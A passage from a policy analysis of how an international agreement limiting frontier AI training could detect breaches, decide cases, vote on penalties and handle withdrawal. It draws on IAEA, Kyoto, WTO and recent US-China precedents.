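The alert can come from many sources. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chip inspections, power measurements and whistleblowers, among others.

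### From nuclear inspectors to the Security Council

At the IAEA, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. If so, the Board tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

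Inspectors found uranium particles at places in Iran that the government had never declared. From 2019 the Director General pressed Iran for explanations, and the Board supported him with five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024. At the end of May 2025 he reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. He could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside inspection.

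On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. Nineteen governments voted in favour, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven governments abstained and two did not vote. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure to cooperate, so the Board did not have to prove that Iran was building a weapon.

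The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States. Reporting Iran required a second resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding (Arab News, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Three months earlier, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) had recorded that Iran still had not corrected the breach and that inspectors had been unable to check its enriched uranium for a year.

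The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 in September, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. One member could not vote because it owed the agency money, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any sanctions.

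The Board reached a finding only twelve days after the Director General's report. Most of the delay came from an inquiry with no deadline and a referral that required its own vote. An AI agreement could avoid both by setting a deadline for the inquiry and letting a finding lead directly to a recommended penalty. It should also set its voting threshold carefully. Two thirds of the whole Board is 24 governments, and requiring that many votes in favour would have blocked both resolutions. If resolutions had instead passed by default unless two thirds of the Board objected, Iran would have needed 24 objections to block each one, and only three governments voted against each.

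Nobody can say what the June 2025 finding would have achieved by itself, because the Israeli bombing began the next day.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, left decisions on breaches to experts. Under the *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the parties elected ten people with legal experience to an enforcement branch, where they served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Cases came from teams of expert reviewers, from a country reporting itself, or from one country accusing another with supporting evidence.

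If the members could not agree, a decision needed three quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest. Suppose all ten members vote and four of them come from industrialised countries. Any three members can block a decision, and so can any two from industrialised countries, because the other two are not a majority of four. The double majority assured each group that the other could not outvote it, but it also made decisions easier to block.

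A country that broke the accounting rules could lose the right to trade emission allowances. A country that exceeded its target would lose the right to sell them, and its allowance for the next period would shrink by 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess.

Cases about trading rights followed a faster track, with time limits that add up to about 14 weeks. UNFCCC (2008) describes two such cases. The branch received a case about Greece's system for estimating emissions on 31 December 2007 and made its final decision 108 days later. It dropped a case against Canada after 62 days, following a hearing. But the expert review that led to the Canadian case had taken almost 13 months, so a deadline for the decision alone does not make the whole procedure fast.

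Countries often waited longer to regain their trading rights. According to the committee's 2012 report to the UNFCCC, it took Ukraine about five months, Lithuania and Romania more than ten, and Croatia 26. In July 2012 the branch refused Lithuania's request because problems remained. It restored the country's rights that October, after experts visited.

If the reviewers reported that no problem remained, the branch had to restore a country's rights unless the branch itself saw a problem. An AI agreement could go further and make lifting a penalty as easy as imposing one, by restoring a violator's access automatically after a clean inspection unless two thirds of the council object.

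Croatia's case also tested the appeal procedure. Croatia disputed how the reviewers had calculated its emission allowance and appealed in January 2010. A country could appeal only over an emission target, and only if it believed it had been denied a fair procedure. The penalty stayed in force during the appeal. A meeting of all the parties could overturn the decision only with three quarters of the votes cast, and the case would then have gone back to the branch.

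The parties never ruled on the appeal because Croatia withdrew it, as the UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) records. Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures that December and regained its rights on 8 February 2012 (UNFCCC, 2012). The high threshold protected the experts from political pressure, but a meeting held about once a year is too slow to correct an urgent mistake, which standing judges could correct in weeks.

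Canada avoided a ruling on its emissions target by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, told parliament that Canada was using its legal right to withdraw. He said the government had made clear since 2006 that it would not implement the Protocol, and that a treaty without commitments from the United States and China would not work, according to IISD (2011), a sustainable development institute. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended. The branch could judge a country's total emissions only after that period, so it never ruled on Canada's, which were well above the target.

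An AI agreement should therefore state that withdrawal does not end an open case or cancel a penalty for an earlier breach. A departing government might ignore this, but the remaining parties would still have to withhold their chips from it.

### Who recommends a penalty

The power to recommend a penalty could go to any party, an expert panel or the secretariat. If any party can recommend one, no single office can block a case. But no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which suggests that governments seldom dare to accuse one another. A government that does may be pursuing a trade dispute.

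The secretariat works full-time and already has the inspection data, but a government that wants to stop a case would need to pressure only its director. An expert panel is harder to influence because it has several members, but they work part-time and may not be available at short notice. The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee reported in 2012 that it had trouble getting enough members to attend its meetings. It also considered paid travel for every member essential to their independence.

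The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. Any party could open a case, and the secretariat would have to investigate within a fixed time. At least five members of a seven-person panel would have to confirm the finding before a recommendation went to the council. The council would then know that people outside the secretariat had checked the evidence. A panel that confirmed every finding for years would probably not be checking carefully.

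The director needs protection from governments as well. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA's Director General needs the support of two thirds of the Board, so 12 of its 35 governments can block a candidate. In April 2002, at the request of the United States, the members of the OPCW voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its first director, José Bustani. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful.

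A director who cannot be re-elected has less reason to please governments. The agreement could limit the director to one seven-year term and allow dismissal only if a court finds misconduct. It could also fix the budget several years ahead and bar the director from working for a government or an AI developer for three years afterwards. The secretariat could draw panel members by lot for each case from a list approved by the parties, so governments would not know in advance whom to lobby. Panel members and outside advisers should have legal immunity for their work. UNFCCC's 2008 report noted that experts who advised Kyoto's branches had no such immunity.

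### Evidence from intelligence services

Intelligence services may be the first to discover a secret project, but other countries cannot easily check the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this difficulty among the main drawbacks of relying on national intelligence. In February 2003, for example, the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council about Iraqi weapons programmes, and inspectors never found the weapons. The countries with the best intelligence services would also be more likely to accuse their rivals than their friends.

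Even a good service will produce many false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of suspicious sites are hosting a forbidden training run, and a service reports 80% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones. The chance that a reported site is guilty is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

A second report of the same quality from an independent service raises the chance to about 0.84. If both services relied on the same informant, the chance stays at 0.25.

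The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do. One credible report is enough for an inspection, which does little harm to an innocent state. A temporary freeze on chip deliveries should need two independent sources. A trade ban should require the panel to find the evidence clear and convincing after hearing the accused state.

Drafters also have to decide whether to admit evidence that an intelligence service will not show to the accused. Excluding it is fair to the accused but could leave the secretariat unable to act on a true report. If it is admitted, the accused cannot answer it properly, even if a lawyer with a security clearance examines it on the accused's behalf. A reasonable compromise is to accept secret evidence as grounds for opening a case and sending inspectors, but never as the only basis for a finding.

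### Refusing an inspection

If a state refuses to let inspectors in, the secretariat may never get the evidence it needs. Baker and colleagues describe two remedies. The agreement can define the refusal as a breach in itself, or create a presumption that the state is hiding a more serious breach.

Defining the refusal as a breach is easier to justify, because the secretariat only has to show that it asked for access and did not get it. The finding against Iran was of this kind. But on the sample ladder of penalties, shutting out inspectors carries a lighter penalty than a concealed training run, so a government with a run to hide would do better to refuse access. The presumption removes that incentive, but it can punish a state that is protecting an unrelated military secret.

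An agreement could use both remedies in turn. A refusal would count as a breach after 48 hours. If it lasted another month, the panel could presume that a forbidden run was taking place, unless the state offered another way to check. Inspectors could, for example, count the chips and measure the power supply while the operator covered unrelated equipment.

A state should be excused when a visit is physically impossible, but it should have to prove that. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that military strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". If war or an accident has closed a site, inspectors should be able to ask for records and remote measurements until they can return.

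### A hidden run of 90 days

In this invented case, State A starts an undeclared training run on 2,000 H100 chips and expects it to last 90 days. By the earlier arithmetic, the run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and pass the MIRI draft's limit on day 6. On day 10 an employee tells the secretariat about the run, and electricity records support the claim.

The slow timetable uses Kyoto's faster time limits, followed by a 30-day objection period. The fast timetable uses the rules suggested above and adds an interim freeze on chip deliveries. Both assume that State A refuses access and that too few council members object to block any penalty.

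| Day | Slow timetable | Fast timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alert | Alert |
| 12 | | Preliminary finding, access request, freeze on chip deliveries |
| 14 | | The refusal becomes a breach |
| 19 | | State A's reply is due |
| 22 | | The panel confirms the breach; the secretariat recommends switching off the site and the other penalties for refusing access |
| 24 | The experts agree to hear the case | |
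| 25 | | The switch-off order takes effect after three days |
| 44 | | The panel may now presume a forbidden run |
| 50 | | The panel does so; the secretariat recommends the heaviest penalties |
| 52 | | The other penalties for refusing access take effect |
| 66 | Preliminary finding | |
| 80 | | The heaviest penalties take effect |
| 90 | Training ends | Training ends if State A has ignored the order |
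| 94 | State A's second reply is due | |
| 108 | Final decision and recommended penalty | |
| 138 | The penalty takes effect | |

Under the slow timetable, State A has a finished model for 48 days before any penalty begins. Under the fast one, it is ordered to switch off the site when the run is 28% complete. If it ignores the order, it faces the heaviest penalties ten days before the model is ready, while it can still gain something by stopping.

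The freeze can stop State A from adding imported chips to speed up the run, but it does not slow training on chips State A already has. If another 2,000 chips arrived on day 30 and doubled the speed, training would end on day 60, before the heaviest penalties took effect. The freeze should require approval from both the secretariat and one panel member, so that no single office can stop a country's imports.

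Even the fast timetable takes 15 days from the alert to a switch-off order. That would be fast enough to stop this run if the alert came before day 75, but too slow for a run that lasted only 12 days. Continuous monitoring of the chips would have to catch a run that short.

### The same timetable with an innocent state

State B, also invented, has a cluster of 2,000 chips for weather forecasting, which it declared under the wrong address. On day 10 a foreign intelligence service reports a secret data centre there, and satellite images show new cooling equipment. The secretariat requests access on day 12 and freezes a delivery of 5,000 chips to another site. State B admits the inspectors on day 14. They check the machines and the logs, and on day 21 the secretariat closes the case and ends the freeze.

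State B has lost nine days' use of 5,000 chips, worth about $2.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The agreement should entitle State B to this amount without proof that the secretariat was negligent. The money should come from a separate fund, because a secretariat that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate to act on a good tip. A government that knowingly supplied false evidence should repay the fund.

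A freeze should also have an expiry date, in case the secretariat delays. If it lapsed after 14 days unless the panel had confirmed a breach, State B's chips would be unfrozen on day 26 even if nobody had closed the case.

The harm is greater if the inspectors misread the logs and the panel repeats their mistake on day 22. State B's site would then be switched off on day 25. If State B has five days to appeal and the judges have 15 days to rule on both the facts and the procedure, they would clear it by day 42, before any trade penalties were due to begin on day 52. By day 42, the freeze would have lasted 30 days and the switch-off 17, and compensation at the same price would be about $8.8 million. The same appeal would not help State A, because the switch-off order stays in force while the judges decide.

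State B should get its access back on the day it wins its case, without a council vote. Chip suppliers should deliver its delayed order first, and the secretariat should publish the result as prominently as the accusation. Compensation cannot restore the secrecy of anything the inspectors saw, so inspectors should examine the logs on site and take away only what they need for the finding.

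## Deciding who votes: the United States, China and smaller coalitions

Both timetables assumed that the council members who objected to a penalty would be too few to stop it. That is plausible if the accused is a small country that imports its chips, but much less so if it is the United States or China. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, and many governments on any council would depend on one of them for trade or defence.

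The United States also controls much of what a council could withhold. Suppose a cut-off of chips, computing power and models would cost most violators $250 billion, and American companies supply 70% of what they would lose. If the United States is the violator, its own companies keep supplying it, and the penalty costs it only $75 billion. That is less than the $100 billion gain in the earlier example, so the penalty would not deter the breach even if it were certain to be imposed. A voting rule cannot change this, but it determines whether the other members can impose the penalties they have.

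### How weighted votes can defeat default approval

In the earlier calculations, each member had one vote. Large states often reject this because a majority of small states could impose a penalty that the large ones would have to carry out. The usual alternative is to weight votes by population, economic output or, in an AI agreement, computing power. The United States and China would prefer different measures, because China has about 17% of the world's people but, by the count mentioned earlier, less than 6% of its frontier AI chips, while the United States has about 4% of the people and probably most of the chips.

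Suppose the accused, State A, holds a share *w* of all votes and its allies hold a share *u*. If State A may not vote, its allies' share of the remaining votes is

*u* / (1 − *w*).

The table applies this to a council of fifteen in which State A has three allies. The weights are invented.

| Basis for the votes | State A | Three allies | Eleven others | Allies' share without State A | Can the allies block a penalty alone? |
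|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 7% | 20% | 73% | 21% | No |
| Population | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% | No |
| Economic output | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% | Yes, if a simple majority is enough |
| Computing power | 60% | 28% | 12% | 70% | Yes, even if it takes two thirds |

With economic weights, barring State A from the vote raises its allies' share from 40% to 57%, because the total weight shrinks. Three governments could then stop a penalty that the other eleven support. Drafters could prevent this by keeping State A's weight in the total. But if State A has 60% of the weight, the other fourteen members could never reach even a simple majority, so they could not stop a mistaken penalty against it.

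Weighted voting also helps a large state punish others. If blocking a penalty takes two thirds of the votes, a member with more than a third can ensure that any penalty recommended against another member takes effect, because the rest cannot block it without that member's votes. Where a decision needs votes in favor to pass, even a small share can be enough to block it. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85%.

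### Double majorities and permanent seats

A double majority requires both a share of the members and a share of the voting weight. The Global Environment Facility requires 60% of its participants and 60% of contributions when its council holds a formal vote. A double majority makes a penalty harder to impose under ordinary approval but harder to block under default approval, because the objectors then have to meet both tests. If each test were two thirds, State A's three allies would need seven more governments to join them.

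That protection would disadvantage small states. Suppose the accused is one of the eleven smaller members, with about 3% of the economic weight, and the other ten all object. They are more than two thirds of the fourteen voters but have only 28% of the remaining weight, so the penalty takes effect. Equal votes on penalties would treat large and small accused states more fairly, and the agreement could use economic weights for its budget instead.

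Large states would still want a guaranteed place on the council. A permanent seat gives them information and a vote in every case. It need not include a veto, which would let them block any case against themselves. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so none can lose its veto without agreeing. Drafters who grant a veto to get an AI agreement started should therefore expect the veto to stay.

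### A council of two

The council in the MIRI draft starts with only the United States and China, although it could admit others later. Scher and colleagues argue that starting with these two reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer governments have to approve each change.

Because this council acts by consensus, China and the United States would each have to vote for any finding against itself. The chance of a penalty, *s*, is therefore close to zero for the two countries that matter most. Article III also makes the council responsible for approving challenge inspections, so on that wording either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

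Negative consensus would reverse this. A recommended penalty against China would take effect unless both members objected, so the United States could let it through by staying silent. Barring the accused from the vote would have much the same effect, leaving the decision to the accuser. A council of two has no intermediate threshold like ten votes out of fifteen, so either the accused can always stop a penalty or the accuser can always impose one that the technical staff have recommended.

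The staff would then become the main target of pressure. The two members jointly appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, so either can block a candidate or a second term. They also pay the agreement's whole regular budget, and either could severely disrupt the staff's work by withholding its share.

Scher and colleagues give each country some power to act alone. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could stop the other's runs of that size without a finding of breach. This resembles using negative consensus to impose a limited penalty, but with no deadline or duty to give reasons.

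### Whether either would accept it

A government offered negative consensus would have to weigh its power over the rival against the rival's power over it. Let *r* be the chance that the rule prevents a breach by the rival and *B* the value of preventing it. Let *e* be the chance that the rival uses the rule for an unjustified penalty, and *H* the harm from that penalty. The rule is worth accepting if

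*r* × *B* > *e* × *H*.

If *r* is 0.2, *B* is $300 billion, *e* is one third and *H* is $250 billion, the government should refuse the offer, because it would gain $60 billion and lose about $83 billion. If the penalty could cost it at most $100 billion, the expected harm would drop to about $33 billion and the offer would be worth taking. Negative consensus is therefore more realistic for limited penalties than for the heaviest ones.

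Neither government seemed willing to accept the heavy version in 2026. President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States had wanted a penalty it could trigger alone in the Iran deal, but that penalty could never apply to the United States. China's foreign ministry said China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China can already veto UN sanctions.

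The United States and China might accept a rule closer to what each can already do. If one side seriously breaches a treaty between two countries, international law lets the other suspend or end it. The agreement could let each superpower withdraw the benefits it provides, such as chip sales, once the agreement's neutral staff had confirmed a breach. Other members would have to follow unless a majority of them objected.

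Another option is to exclude both the United States and China from the vote when one accuses the other, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. Suppose each picks two of the five remaining members and they choose the fifth together. If three objections block a penalty, the fifth member probably decides the case, under great pressure from both sides. If blocking takes four objections, the two members the accuser picked can let any recommended penalty through by not objecting, which is much like negative consensus.

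### The earlier draft with an elected council

An earlier draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Article III creates a conference in which every party has one vote, and a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council but no veto, and the other ten members serve two-year terms.

| | Website draft | MIRI draft |
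|---|---|---|
| Council members at the start | Fifteen | The United States and China |
| Votes needed for a penalty | A majority | Consensus |
| Votes needed to appoint the Director-General | Two thirds of the council | Both members |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |
| Who can change the voting rule | All parties, each of which can block | The council alone |

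In the website draft, the two-thirds rule applies only to choosing or dismissing the Director-General and to the quorum. A penalty needs a simple majority, which neither the United States nor China could block alone. But the draft is unclear about how to count the majority. One passage uses "a majority" without qualification, while another refers to members "present and voting". The earlier vote of seven to four with four abstentions would pass if only votes cast are counted, but fail if a majority means eight of the fifteen members.

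Article III does not bar the accused from voting either. The quorum is ten, so the accused and five allies could block a decision by staying away. If both gaps were closed, the website draft would be much harder on a superpower than the MIRI draft, so the United States and China would be less likely to join.

### What the two governments had agreed by late 2026

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China calls the talks an AI dialogue in its own statement. In both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments also promise a channel for reporting AI incidents.

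In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

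By early December, no one had publicly reported that the dialogue's November exchange had taken place. The two presidents expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree which incidents to tell each other about, and probably hire technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

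The talks have produced no limit on training and no penalties. They fit the early stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which starts with joint declarations, moves on to secure channels, advance notice of large training runs and confidential lists of data centres, and sets binding limits later. An incident channel could still give the two governments practice in agreeing on what happened, which they would need to do before imposing any penalty.

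### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-powers proposal would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This way, no member would have to restrict trade with a superpower while the group was too small to have much influence.

The threshold is within reach. On rough figures for 2025, the EU and India together have about 21% of world output and 23% of the population. The threshold would be much harder to reach without India. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil and Mexico produce about a third of world output but have only about 13% of the population, so they would need several other populous countries to join them.

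Neither measure covers chips. A coalition could meet both conditions and have little that an AI developer needs, or it could miss the population target but control the machines that make advanced chips. Drafters could add a third condition, such as requiring the countries that are the main suppliers of chipmaking machines to join. But because of ASML's monopoly, that condition would let the Dutch government decide whether the agreement ever took effect.

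### Free riding

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive when no outside authority enforces them. Such a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simplified example, suppose a country that exercises restraint loses 10 and gives every country, inside the treaty or not, a benefit of 3. Three countries acting together would each lose 10 and receive 9, so they would not act. Four would each receive 12, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other three would stop too, so all four stay. A fifth country would lose 10 by joining and receive only 3 more, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stays at four members, even if there are 100 countries and each would gain 290 if they all joined.

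A middle-powers agreement on AI may do worse than this, because restraint by four countries achieves very little if the United States and China keep racing. A halt by only those two would also achieve little, because the next country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues.

Trade restrictions can give countries a reason to join an agreement by making it expensive to stay outside. Barrett later argued that they helped the Montreal Protocol in this way, once enough countries had joined. William Nordhaus tested a similar idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015) by simulating a club of regions that charge a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. Without the tariff, no club lasted. Small tariffs held a large club together if the agreed carbon price was modest, but even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region at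 the highest price he tried.

An AI coalition differs from Nordhaus's club in two ways. A tariff can raise money for the country that charges it, whereas a chip ban costs the exporter sales, so coalition members have more reason not to carry out the penalty. Nordhaus also wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, but middle powers penalising the United States or China could not count on that protection.

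### Retaliation and pressure on single members

Retaliation means a club must be much larger to attract new members. If an outsider loses 0.4 for each percent of the world economy that shuts it out, and joining costs it 10, it gains by joining once the members have more than 25% of the world economy. If outsiders retaliate by shutting out the members in the same way, that threshold rises to 62.5%. The United States and China produce a little over 40% of world output, so if both stayed out and retaliated fully, all the other countries together would fall short of the threshold.

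These numbers are invented, and full retaliation is an extreme case that would hurt both superpowers. Each would be tempted to keep trading with the coalition while the other lost that trade. The proposal relies partly on this rivalry. If one superpower changed its mind and joined, the other would be at a severe disadvantage, so the coalition might then grow quickly.

Pressuring one member at a time is easier and therefore more likely. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington could offer Brazil faster licences if it left the coalition. China has similar tools. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but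 the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

In a coalition of only the EU and India, India would be the obvious target for pressure to leave, because its departure would cut the members' share of world population from 23% to less than 6%. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, but this one would have lost much of its market. The agreement would be safer if it took effect only once the coalition could lose any one member and still have 20% of both world output and world population. Members could also share the losses when a superpower retaliates against one of them.

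A coalition of middle powers probably could not stop a determined American or Chinese project. But it could build a working secretariat and settle the voting rule before the superpowers joined. China joined the WTO in 2001 under rules that others had negotiated, including negative consensus, because it wanted access to members' markets.

### Entry thresholds and new members

An entry threshold protects the first members from bearing the costs alone, but it also gives power to the states needed to meet it.

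| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Eleven parties with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | It took effect in January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including rich countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | It took effect in February 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All of 44 named states | It has never taken effect |

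After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the remaining rich countries could not reach the 55% threshold for bringing it into force without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for its entry into the WTO. The test-ban treaty can take effect only once 44 listed states have ratified it, and two of them, the United States and China, have not. An AI agreement that names both countries in its entry clause gives each a veto over whether it takes effect, before its council can hold a vote.

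The agreement also needs rules for new members. An ally of the accused could join halfway through a case to object, so a new member should vote only in cases that open after it joins. The first members could reserve council seats for the United States and China, but should not offer either of them a veto in exchange for joining.

### Changing the voting rule

The two drafts differ on who controls amendments, including changes to the voting rules. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect once the council reaches consensus. Other parties can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on amendments. The United States and China could therefore give themselves new powers over every other member. Under Article XIV of the website draft, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and any single party can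 then reject it.

Preventing parties from weakening a rule also prevents them from fixing it. The WTO can change its dispute procedure only by consensus, so the United States could not repeal negative consensus and instead blocked the appointment of judges. A better clause might let three quarters of all parties, including at least half of the council, change the objection threshold. The change should apply only to later cases, so that members cannot protect an ally by changing the rule before a vote.

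The MIRI draft has a quicker procedure for technical limits. The Director-General can change a training threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If two members each have a veto, either could block approval, and the old threshold would return when the thirty days end.

### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, while Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four. Finke argues that a member may need to leave if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so four months' notice would let the member respond in time.

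A four-month notice period for withdrawal is too short for a slow enforcement procedure. In the earlier example, the slow timetable took 128 days from the first alert to the penalty, so a government that gave notice on the day of the alert would leave the agreement about a week before the penalty began. The fast timetable would still work because it reaches the heaviest penalties in 70 days. Alternatively, an AI agreement could keep a country bound until any open case against it is closed. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, under which a country that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over.

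Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. A country would then lose a great deal by leaving, but Finke warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to break it. A government might also refuse to join.

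### Deciding when the limits end

Finke proposes an agreement that would end after five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

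The default matters here too, because an extension requires agreement, and a state that wants the limits to end can simply refuse. Finke suggests that approval by a designated group of members might be enough to move to the next phase. The reverse default would keep the limits in force unless two thirds of the members voted to lift them, but a state that expected to be in the minority would hesitate to join.

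The conditions for ending the limits can also create vetoes. If the limits ended only after a named country joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in force by staying out. If they ended after a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong them could cause an incident.

Penalties weaken as a fixed end date for the agreement approaches. On the sample ladder, a concealed training run leads to at least three years of penalties, over which the violator had to lose 208 in total. If the agreement ended one year after the penalties began, the violator would lose only about 69, less than the 100 it gained. Finke notes that developers could also spend the final years preparing for a rapid restart. The agreement should therefore state that a penalty runs for its full term even if the limits end first, and that exporters must keep applying it until that term is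 over.

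## What changes when AI companies join

In every council described so far, only states had votes. But private companies train most frontier models, make the chips and run the data centres. If they joined the agreement, a council could penalise them directly and ask them to carry out penalties against others. It could also give them votes, but this is much riskier because a company may be the violator's rival, supplier or shareholder.

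### Penalising a developer directly

A treaty binds states, so a council normally acts against a developer through the law of the country where the developer operates. The agreement would require each party to give its regulator the necessary powers and to use them within a fixed time after a council decision.

| Penalty | What the developer loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to halt training | The run, and time against its competitors | A court may suspend the order |
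| Suspended licence | The right to train any large model | The country needs a licensing law first |
| Loss of computing power | The ability to train models and serve customers | Innocent customers lose the service too |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Government customers | Some developers have few of them |
| Bar on responsible officers | The careers of the people who decided | It can be hard to prove who decided |
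| Compulsory resident evaluators | Secrecy and some speed | Evaluators may grow too friendly with the staff |

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, safety institutes could order a pause only after finding the risk unacceptable, which is hard to prove. Scholefield and colleagues point out that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, and that a model that passes a test for a dangerous skill is not necessarily dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, whose work they review, would therefore require the developer to supply evidence of safety. A regulator could then halt a training run if that evidence was missing, much as the MIRI draft would require chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot check them.

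*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes that national regulators license the training of large models, data centres and new uses of AI. A regulator that could suspend any of the three licences could stop the next training run while letting hospitals keep using the old model. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that no single body could cover the range of risks, and that both the industry and its opponents would pressure it. He would leave much of the checking to private firms.

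The United States has already used two of these penalties on one of its own companies, without any law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A government can evidently act fast against a developer, but nobody outside the talks could tell what Anthropic had to do in return.

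Earlier that year, the Pentagon used exclusion from public contracts against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Claude a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using it, although it was at first unclear whether they could still use it in their other business. The interviewer in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (Mounk) notes that the United States usually reserves this designation for companies like Huawei. A penalty meant for unsafe developers can also punish a developer for its safety rules. An AI agreement should list the breaches that justify exclusion and let the developer appeal to someone other than the customer.

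An advantage of barring individuals from office is that their company cannot bear the penalty for them. British courts can disqualify a company director for up to 15 years, and American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running listed companies. A bar would suit false declarations signed by an officer better than accidents that nobody ordered.

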